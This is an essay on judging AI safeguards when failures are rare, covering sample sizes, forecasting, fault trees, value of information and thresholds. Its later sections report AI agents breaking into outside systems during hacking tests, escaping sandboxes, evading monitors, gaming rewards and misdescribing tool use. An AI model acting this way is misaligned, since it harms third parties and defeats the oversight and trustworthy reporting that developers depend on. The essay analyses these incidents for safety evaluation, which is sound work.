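
With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less. The table shows how many clean prompts this takes and what a company would learn from 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

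| Harm rate if unsafe | Clean prompts needed | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 0.77 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 0.97 | 95% |

The number of prompts needed depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how bad it is. Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, to about 1,830 in the first row, while making the harm a hundred times rarer multiplies it by a hundred.

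This makes catastrophic losses look easier to handle than they are, because Kaur's acceptable model always has half the harm rate of the unsafe one. In the last row, the acceptable model gives a harmful response to 1 prompt in 20,000. If the harm were help with a nerve agent, a company with a billion requests a day could hardly accept that rate. A larger loss should lower the acceptable rate, and lower rates take much more testing. The loss ratio also applies to a company relying on a safeguard to justify a release, but a company adding a filter to a model already in service can act on far less evidence.

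Showing that a safeguard halves the harm rate is harder than getting a clean result, because chance affects the counts both with and without the safeguard. Kaur calculates that a company needs about 3,679 prompts in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, again with a one-sided test at the 5% level. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 371,000 prompts in each arm.

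Kaur also writes that at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful response. Both results favour the acceptable model, the second by about 7 to 1, because the unsafe model would give about five harmful responses in 520 prompts. The comparison is therefore not a reason to discount a failure. For much rarer harms, a single harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean run hardly changes them.

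### Fewer trials than there seem to be

All these numbers assume independent trials, but the people who write test prompts usually produce many versions of each request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 915 prompts in the table are then worth about 270 independent ones, and the company needs roughly 3,100. Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation for rare events.

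Red-teamers' queries, such as those in Anthropic's classifier tests, are even less independent. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. For a second trial, the company needs another expert who knows nothing about the first one's attempts.

One red-team campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose an expert would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the expert fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and three independent failures bring it down to about 0.001, well below the 0.01 the company needs. But if the expert would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, each failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67, and even five independent failures bring it down only to 0.13. To judge how reassuring a red team's failure is, the company therefore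 needs to know how often the team breaks acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

The test prompts may also differ from what people send after release. If a model is dangerous only when users write in a language the testers left out, a million test prompts without a failure put no upper limit on the harm that could result when people use that language. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

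### Precursors and surrogate outcomes

When failures are too rare to count, testers can count *precursors*, the more common events that sometimes lead to a failure. Suppose each of the chemical company's plants has two pressure surges a year and 1 surge in 200 causes an explosion, which gives the 1% yearly risk. If the monitoring system lowers the number of surges to 1.4 a year, the company can detect the change with about 58 plant-years in each arm, instead of the 11,600 it would need if it counted explosions. With five plants in each arm, that takes about 12 years.

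The saving depends on the system preventing dangerous surges as often as harmless ones, and counting surges can't show whether it does. The system might prevent only small surges that the operators would have controlled anyway. The number of surges would still fall by 30%, but the plants would explode as often as before, with 1 in 140 of the remaining surges now causing an explosion.

Medical researchers face the same problem with *surrogate outcomes*, measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack can develop into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Some drugs suppressed these extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths.

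The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure. In the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

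The extra beats may well have predicted death well in untreated patients. But a drug can suppress them and harm the heart in another way, so fewer extra beats need not mean fewer deaths among patients who take it. To rely on a surrogate, researchers need evidence, preferably from similar treatments, that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the real outcome.

Philosophers often cite CAST to show that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's dissent. He thinks the drug industry's financial interests did much to create the misplaced confidence, and that the case doesn't show that mechanistic evidence is inferior. Both explanations could be true, and a company that chooses a convenient surrogate for its own safeguard could make both mistakes.

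The researchers could check this surrogate because deaths were common enough among their patients to measure. Testing a mitigation where failures are most common is a sensible way to save time, but the result may not apply elsewhere. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST warning from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

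### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

AI developers have an advantage over cardiologists because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

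Because sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. In their experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

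The method measures the risk of one exact wording, and small changes in wording can greatly change that risk. When the researchers had another model rephrase a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst of 25 versions.

Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk among requests they had held back, but this was easier than predicting what the public will ask. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so the set they used for the forecast contained other rewordings of nearly every request they held back. They also needed access to the model's weights, relied on another AI model to decide which answers were harmful, and tested only small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

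In the Anthropic paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. They measured each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested, and found a regular pattern in the largest ones. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls by a roughly constant fraction each time n grows tenfold.

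Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer, it reaches 6.1 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then elicit the failure about 1.7% of the time, although no test prompt came close to that rate. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest scores in the test.

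For misuse such as requests for chemical-weapons instructions, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. These misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was always below 0.02, but those are the probabilities that matter for a severe failure.

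Jones and colleagues mostly measured a surrogate, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change or attackers adapt.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply from each and had the new model write another. They counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use, but they had improved the method after the model's release.

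OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for several models had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate later observed was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. Better engineering might reduce these errors.

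Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests in the categories where a comparison was possible. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. But over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. It did better on the behaviours that changed a lot, although a company can't know beforehand which those will be.

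Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave well because of it. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case of a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI therefore says it still needs red-teaming and other targeted tests for the rarest failures.

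### Fault trees

Aircraft makers deal with much rarer failures. By the rule of three, showing directly that a fatal system failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without one. Engineers instead build a *fault tree*, working back from the disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several independent parts must fail together, and add them when any one failure would be enough.

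Suppose a nuclear plant loses its cooling only if two backup pumps both fail to start, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. Engineers can show with 95% confidence that a pump fails no more often than that if it starts about 3,000 times in a row without a failure. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance of losing both is about 11 in a million. Testing the pumps separately can't reveal this shared risk. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled almost all of the emergency diesel generators at once.

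Shared causes are an even bigger problem when an attacker is looking for them. Suppose one filter on an AI model checks the user's prompt, another checks the reply, and each misses 1 attack in 100. Multiplying these rates implies that both would miss only 1 attack in 10,000, but an attacker who finds a code that neither filter can read may get through every time. A fault tree is still useful because it shows testers that they should attack both filters together.

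### How the limits affect the four views

The large samples needed to study rare failures are the biggest problem for people who demand proof that a mitigation works. When failures are as rare as 1 in 100,000, almost no affordable trial can provide that proof, so they reject good and bad mitigations alike. If they accept a surrogate measure instead, they may approve something like encainide, a drug that reliably suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

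After a clean test, people who minimise expected loss still depend heavily on their prior. The two priors for the contrast agent gave average risks that differed by a factor of 27, even after 167 patients. The break-even effect of a mitigation would differ by the same factor. Better forecasts would help people who minimise expected loss most, because even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can narrow the range of reasonable priors.

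Limiting the largest regret requires a range of possible risks, which the rule of three can provide. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a year, each failure costs $1 million, and a test of a million conversations found no failures. The 95% upper bound is three failures per million conversations, so the expected loss is between zero and $300 million a year. For a $10 million safeguard that halves the risk, the largest regret is $10 million with it and $140 million without it, so the company should cover 93% of conversations if partial coverage works. A 99% bound raises that share only to 96%. But if the test prompts don't represent real use, the test provides no upper limit on the risk, and the company has to assume one.

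The same mismatch makes fixed safety limits hard to verify. An operator with a limit of one severe failure per billion requests would need 3 billion independent, representative requests without a severe failure to show that it met the limit. It will have to argue from a fault tree or a forecast instead, and its regulator will be judging the quality of that argument more than any measured failure rate.

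### Connecting tests with failures in use

Developers could make their forecasts more trustworthy by publishing them before release and checking them afterwards, as OpenAI did. Comparing the errors for behaviours that occur once in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conversations would be especially useful. If the errors remain roughly constant as behaviours become rarer, there is some reason to extend the method to failures that occur once in 10 million conversations, but there isn't if the errors grow quickly.

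Red teams need a different check. A company can give them a model it knows is vulnerable, among others it believes are acceptable, and record how often they break each kind. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. Without those figures, nobody can tell how strongly a red team's failure to break a model suggests that the model is acceptable.

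To test the mitigation itself, the company could install the monitoring system in a random half of its plants and count pressure surges in both halves. After any explosion, at its own plants or anyone else's, investigators should find out whether a surge came first and whether the system would have prevented it. If most explosions happen without a surge, the company should stop using surges to judge the system. AI companies could test a filter the same way, by counting near-successful attacks and then tracing how any serious misuse got through.

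Outsiders can do only some of this, because user conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that often only a model's developer has the best evidence about how it behaves in use. When OpenAI's researchers ran the simulation on 100,000 public conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for an outside check on common misbehaviour. For weapons-related misuse, outside evaluators would need records of real attacks, including successful ones.

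## Deploy now, or wait for better evidence?

A plant can explode while a company waits for test results. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method for estimating the value of information before collecting it helps the company decide whether to wait.

Engineers expected the chemical company's $2 million monitoring system to remove 30% of an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose they now think the system is equally likely to remove 60% of that loss or none of it. Deploying it still gains $1 million a year on average. But if the company could learn the truth before choosing, it would buy the system only if it worked. It would then be equally likely to gain $4 million a year or nothing, an average of $2 million. The extra $1 million a year is the *expected value of perfect information*.

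*Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (Griffin, 2010) describes this as the upper limit on what research can be worth, because real studies leave some uncertainty. A company that will use the system for three years should therefore pay no more than $3 million to study it. But other companies can use the same results. If 50 companies own similar plants, a conclusive study could be worth up to $150 million to them together, so a regulator or trade association might sensibly pay for a trial that no single company would fund.

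### A six-month trial

Suppose a $0.3 million trial would settle the question in six months. The table shows the company's average gain from each option, in millions of dollars.

| Option | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy untested | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait for the trial | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Deploy while testing | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Over three years, a company that waits for the trial gains $2 million a year for two and a half years, minus the price of the trial. Deploying during the six-month trial adds a gain of $1 million a year for those six months, so it beats waiting by $0.5 million over any period. If the company can't deploy and run the trial at the same time, waiting beats deploying untested only when it will use the system for more than 1.3 years, so the owner of a plant that will close in a year shouldn't wait.

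When a failure would cost more, delay also costs more, but the trial isn't necessarily more valuable. If an explosion would cost ten times as much, deploying untested gains $84 million over three years, waiting gains $72.2 million, and deploying while testing gains $86.2 million. The trial can still save only the $2 million a year that the company would waste on a useless system, while six months without the system costs $14 million on average. At that explosion cost, waiting would beat deploying untested only over a period of nearly 15 years.

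Real trials can also give wrong results. Suppose this one passes 80% of working systems and 5% of useless ones. With the original $10 million expected loss, deploying during the trial would then gain $4.1 million over three years, and waiting for the result would gain $3.6 million. With the costlier explosion, a system that failed the trial would still have a 17% chance of working, and keeping it would gain $8.4 million a year on average. The company would therefore keep the system whatever the result, so the trial wouldn't be worth paying for.

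That changes if the system could backfire, for example by raising the risk of the costlier explosion by 30% when it doesn't work. Perfect information would then be worth $16 million a year, and a failed trial should lead the company to remove the system. Before paying for a trial, the company should therefore ask which results would change its decision.

The company should also ask whether a six-month trial could settle the matter. Ten plants have only about a 5% chance of even one explosion in that time, so the trial would have to count pressure surges instead, which have the drawbacks of any precursor. Griffin points out that a cheap study can make a more expensive one unnecessary. If a bench test shows that the sensors don't detect surges, the company can skip the trial.

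### Choices that cannot be undone

So far the company could cancel the system at no cost if the trial went badly. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area permanently now or preserve it and decide later. They showed that when better information is coming, even someone indifferent to risk should require more than a positive expected benefit before developing. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that people who plan around average outcomes and ignore what they may learn later make irreversible choices too often. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called *option value*.

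Suppose installing the monitoring system also costs $2 million, which the company can't recover. A company that deploys immediately always pays this, while one that waits pays it only if the system works. With the $10 million expected loss, deploying while testing would then gain $3.2 million over three years, and waiting would gain $3.7 million. Waiting is better if installation costs more than $1 million, or more than $28 million with the costlier explosion.

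Reversing a decision can also have less obvious drawbacks. Griffin mentions the cost of telling everyone about the change and the possible loss of credibility. If a regulator orders a safeguard and withdraws the order a year later, companies may be slower to obey the next one.

But an explosion can't be undone either, so if the company can switch the monitoring system off next month, adopting it now preserves more options than leaving the neighbours unprotected. Waiting preserves more options when the decision is whether to release a dangerous AI model. A developer that withholds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can still publish them later, but it can't recall the copies once they are public.

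### Approval only in research

Britain's health service faces the same choice with new treatments. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes two options between approval and rejection. Under *approval with research*, doctors can use a treatment widely while researchers study it. Under *only in research*, patients can get it only by joining a suitable study.

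Approving a medical treatment while continuing to study it is the equivalent of deploying a mitigation while testing it. This makes sense if the treatment already looks worth its price, the study is worth its cost, the research can continue after approval, and there are no large irrecoverable costs. But approval can prevent the research. Patients may not want to risk being assigned the old treatment, doctors may think it unethical to ask them to, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a study that could only hurt sales. The health service then has to weigh the treatment's benefit to current patients against the benefit of better evidence to future patients.

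The hospital group has this problem with its second check of prescriptions, because checking them all leaves no comparison group. Its first trial found a net benefit of $2,000 per 1,000 prescriptions, with a standard error s of $1,840. If the group has no other information, the expected loss from wrongly adopting the check is

s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))],

where z is the estimate divided by s, about 1.09, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This comes to about $130 per 1,000 prescriptions, which is also the most that perfect information could save.

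A trial with a 90% chance of proving that the check repays its cost would leave about 144,000 prescriptions unchecked and forgo an expected benefit of $288,000. Even if the trial removed all doubt, the group would need more than 2.2 million later prescriptions to recover that sum. A group that expects fewer should either start checking, knowing it may never have proof, or look for a cheaper study.

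If the hospitals can't all start at once, they may not have to choose between deploying now and waiting for better evidence. The group can draw lots for the starting order and compare the hospitals that have begun with those still waiting. Every hospital eventually gets the check, whereas partial deployment to limit regret leaves some cases uncovered indefinitely.

For some mitigations, the necessary evidence becomes available only after widespread use. Claxton and colleagues give rare side effects as an example. They conclude that a health service should sometimes approve a treatment it expects not to be worth its price, if approval is the only way to learn more and the information is valuable enough. Suppose the monitoring system has only a 30% chance of working, so that deploying it loses $0.2 million a year on average. If six months of use and a $0.3 million study would show whether it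 works, deploying it still gains $2.6 million on average over three years, because the company would then keep the system only if it worked.

A lower price can remove the need for research because a wrong decision would waste less money. But Claxton and colleagues note that a health service may reasonably restrict even a free treatment to use in research if it might harm patients. The same applies to a free safeguard that might distract a plant's operators.

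In its case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research, the University of York says this work helped shape the rules on "only in research" in NICE's 2013 methods guide. York also says the guide contributed to a rise in manufacturers' discount schemes, from 30 between 2007 and 2014 to 214 in the years after. York had an interest in claiming credit, but a manufacturer that might otherwise have to wait for a trial does have a reason to cut its price.

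NICE now makes one of four recommendations about a treatment: it can be used, it can be used while evidence is collected, it needs more research, or it should not be used. Its early-use route for medical devices and other health technology allows conditional use during further research if the health service can manage the risks. An outside body such as NICE can withdraw this kind of recommendation if the evidence never arrives. A company that approves its own safeguard on the same terms can quietly forget the study, so it should set a date when approval expires unless there is new data.

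### Shadow deployment

AI developers can collect some evidence about a safeguard before it affects anyone. In *shadow deployment*, a filter scores live traffic but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production-grade classifier this way, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

This is a good way to measure refusals. A rate of 0.05% in a million conversations is 500 refusals, and chance would usually move that count by no more than about 9% in either direction. The developer can also adjust the filter before any user is wrongly refused.

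Shadow deployment provides very little evidence of how many severe failures the filter would prevent. A million conversations may not include a single successful weapons-related jailbreak, and nobody knows how many harmful conversations the filter missed. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a filter that doesn't block them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured robustness separately, through about 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

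A month in shadow mode adds little risk if an older filter is still protecting the service. Without one, the service is exposed for that month, and the developer might do better to start with a strict filter and relax it later. Starting strict makes sense when the developer can correct a wrongful refusal later but can't undo a successful attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar approach for Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers before expanding it.

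### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, after a mistake left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet.

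Both companies then stopped some work while they strengthened their safeguards. Much of the stopped work was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later report on Astra, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

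| Company | Work paused | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied, with restarts one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated, but over by 31 August |
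| Anthropic | Its own hacking evaluations of those models | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | "Several weeks", with some still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI's two reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that it had. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have developed the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks longer.

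Anthropic's reason for the pause was that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where models run.

Anthropic's new classifier looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a sandbox. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected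 to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Neither company reported a controlled trial of the new monitoring. OpenAI later tested the safeguards from its public service against the Hugging Face incident and believes they would have prevented it. This is useful evidence that the research runs lacked protection OpenAI already had, but a test against one known attack gives little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop the next one.

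Adopting the monitoring without a trial was reasonable. The companies can adjust it or switch it off, while a trial that counted break-ins would take a long time and leave outsiders exposed to the unmonitored models. But the monitoring is expensive, because OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the runs it monitors. If those runs cost $500 million a year, the monitoring adds $100 million. If it prevented half of the losses from break-ins, it would break even when the expected losses without it were $200 million a year.

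The pauses are harder to judge. Stopping training for two weeks only postpones the danger unless the safeguards are better when it resumes. Suppose unmonitored training has a weekly probability p of an incident costing L, the new monitoring removes a fraction r of that risk, and each week of delay costs D. Pausing until the monitoring is ready is worthwhile when

p × r × L > D.

If p is 1 in 100, L is $10 billion and D is $50 million, the monitoring must remove at least half of the risk to justify the pause. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays", and a spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release was delayed by some weeks. OpenAI has not given a figure for D.

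A pause can also be worthwhile for what a company learns during it. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. A company can also sometimes undo bad training by restarting from an earlier copy of the model, but it can't undo a break-in at somebody else's business that way. Anthropic restarted from an earlier copy in February, discarding three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards.

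Waiting for the usual tests to reveal a problem would not have helped Anthropic. In September the company wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment (behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions) as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents could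 have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

### Facts that would decide the matter

The most useful thing to learn about the monitoring is what share of dangerous actions it would catch. The companies can measure this without leaving any run unmonitored. They can plant staged escape attempts among ordinary runs, including attempts to evade the monitor, and record how many it stops and how quickly. They can also count the harmless tasks it interrupts. If it caught 30% of realistic attempts, a two-week pause to install it would be hard to justify at the figures above, and a longer pause to build something better might be easier to justify.

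To judge a pause, outsiders would also need to know the number of serious incidents per month of training and the cost of a week's delay. The companies can count incidents in their records, but OpenAI did not notice the July break-in for a week, which suggests that older records may be incomplete. If later searches find many more incidents, the case for stopping unmonitored training strengthens, even if nobody has yet measured how well the new monitoring works.

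Before releasing a model, the developer needs to know whether it could withdraw the model after discovering a problem, and how much harm could occur before then. If the developer can cut off access within an hour and most misuse takes days, a limited release may be a safe way to gather evidence. If one successful attack could be catastrophic, or users could keep their own copies, the developer should get the evidence before release.

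## Should a fixed rule or case-by-case judgement decide?

Before a release, a developer must decide when it has enough evidence. It can commit in advance to a threshold, such as a p-value of 0.05 or a filter that stops 99% of staged attacks, or it can weigh everything it knows when the time comes. Defenders say fixed thresholds restrain bias and self-interest. Critics say people stop thinking once they have a threshold to check a result against. The better choice depends a lot on who sets the threshold.

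### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

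If Rudner is right, choosing a 5% significance level is a value judgement, though usually not a conscious one. He thought scientists would be more objective if they made such judgements openly.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want to use it on children, and a vet might want to use it on pet monkeys, but no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Suppose tests make it 99% likely that the batch is safe. If a bad batch would harm a monkey 20 times as much as a good batch would help it, the vet should use the vaccine when the probability that it is safe is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the ratio for a child is 1,000, the doctor needs a probability of about 99.9%. The scientist can help both by reporting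 the 99% and leaving the choice to them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his view. In practice, Rudner's objection matters little if the reported 99% might really be 98.9%, but it matters much more for a severe failure, where careful people can disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

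Decades later, Heather Douglas raised a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists make choices long before they have a probability to report, and some of those choices make one kind of error more likely than the other. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and treated agreement among four of them as a consensus.

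A pathologist's judgement about which tumours to count can decide whether a result meets a fixed 5% threshold. In an invented example, 10 of 50 dosed rats have clear tumours and another 8 have doubtful ones, while 5 of 50 undosed rats have clear tumours and 1 has a doubtful one. Counting only the clear tumours gives 10 against 5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.13, which misses the threshold. Counting the doubtful ones too gives 18 against 6 and a p-value of 0.005, which meets it.

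Hiding from the pathologists which rats received dioxin is the usual protection against this, and Douglas supports it where it works. But the two highest doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those rats, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides. They could therefore foresee that the more of these growths they counted, the more dangerous dioxin would look.

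A follower of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to report both counts, or to give each doubtful slide a probability of showing cancer. That would pass much of the uncertainty on to the regulator. But they couldn't do this for every choice, because a study includes hundreds and nobody would read the report. Tests on AI models also involve too many choices to report this way. When Anthropic's researchers compared their classifiers, they counted a high-risk vulnerability only if one attack succeeded on more than five of eight questions. Someone more worried about a single weapons recipe than about universal jailbreaks might have counted attacks that succeeded on only one question.

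Douglas thinks scientists' values may affect how much evidence they ask for, but can't themselves be evidence. *Inductive Risk*, a later paper, quotes her advice that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". This is good advice for a disinterested scientist, but Dow was a chemical manufacturer, and the paper industry requested the 1990 count, after which Maine relaxed its regulation. This is worrying even if nobody cheated. A fixed rule for doubtful slides, written before anyone looked at them, would have given the sponsor's interests less influence.

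### What people do with a threshold

A threshold can also make people overlook an obvious difference. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious*, surveyed academics in several fields, including people who had published in leading medical and economics journals. One question described a trial in which patients lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis in group A and 7.5 in group B, with a p-value of 0.27. Respondents only had to say which group had lived longer on average. The answer is group A whatever the p-value is, but researchers tended to treat the averages as no different when p was above 0.05.

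*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), by the same two researchers, found that statisticians did it too. The researchers also asked people which drug they would take to maximise their chance of recovery, given a randomised trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The p-value was 0.025 in one version, and people's preference for A depended heavily on whether it was below 0.05. They should choose A even when the p-value is much higher, because they have to take one of the drugs and A has the better record. If the same percentages came with a p-value of 0.175, and nothing else was known about the drugs, there would still be about a 91% chance that A was better. If 1,000 patients split evenly between the drugs because the difference "isn't significant", about 40 fewer would recover, on the trial's best estimate, than if all took A.

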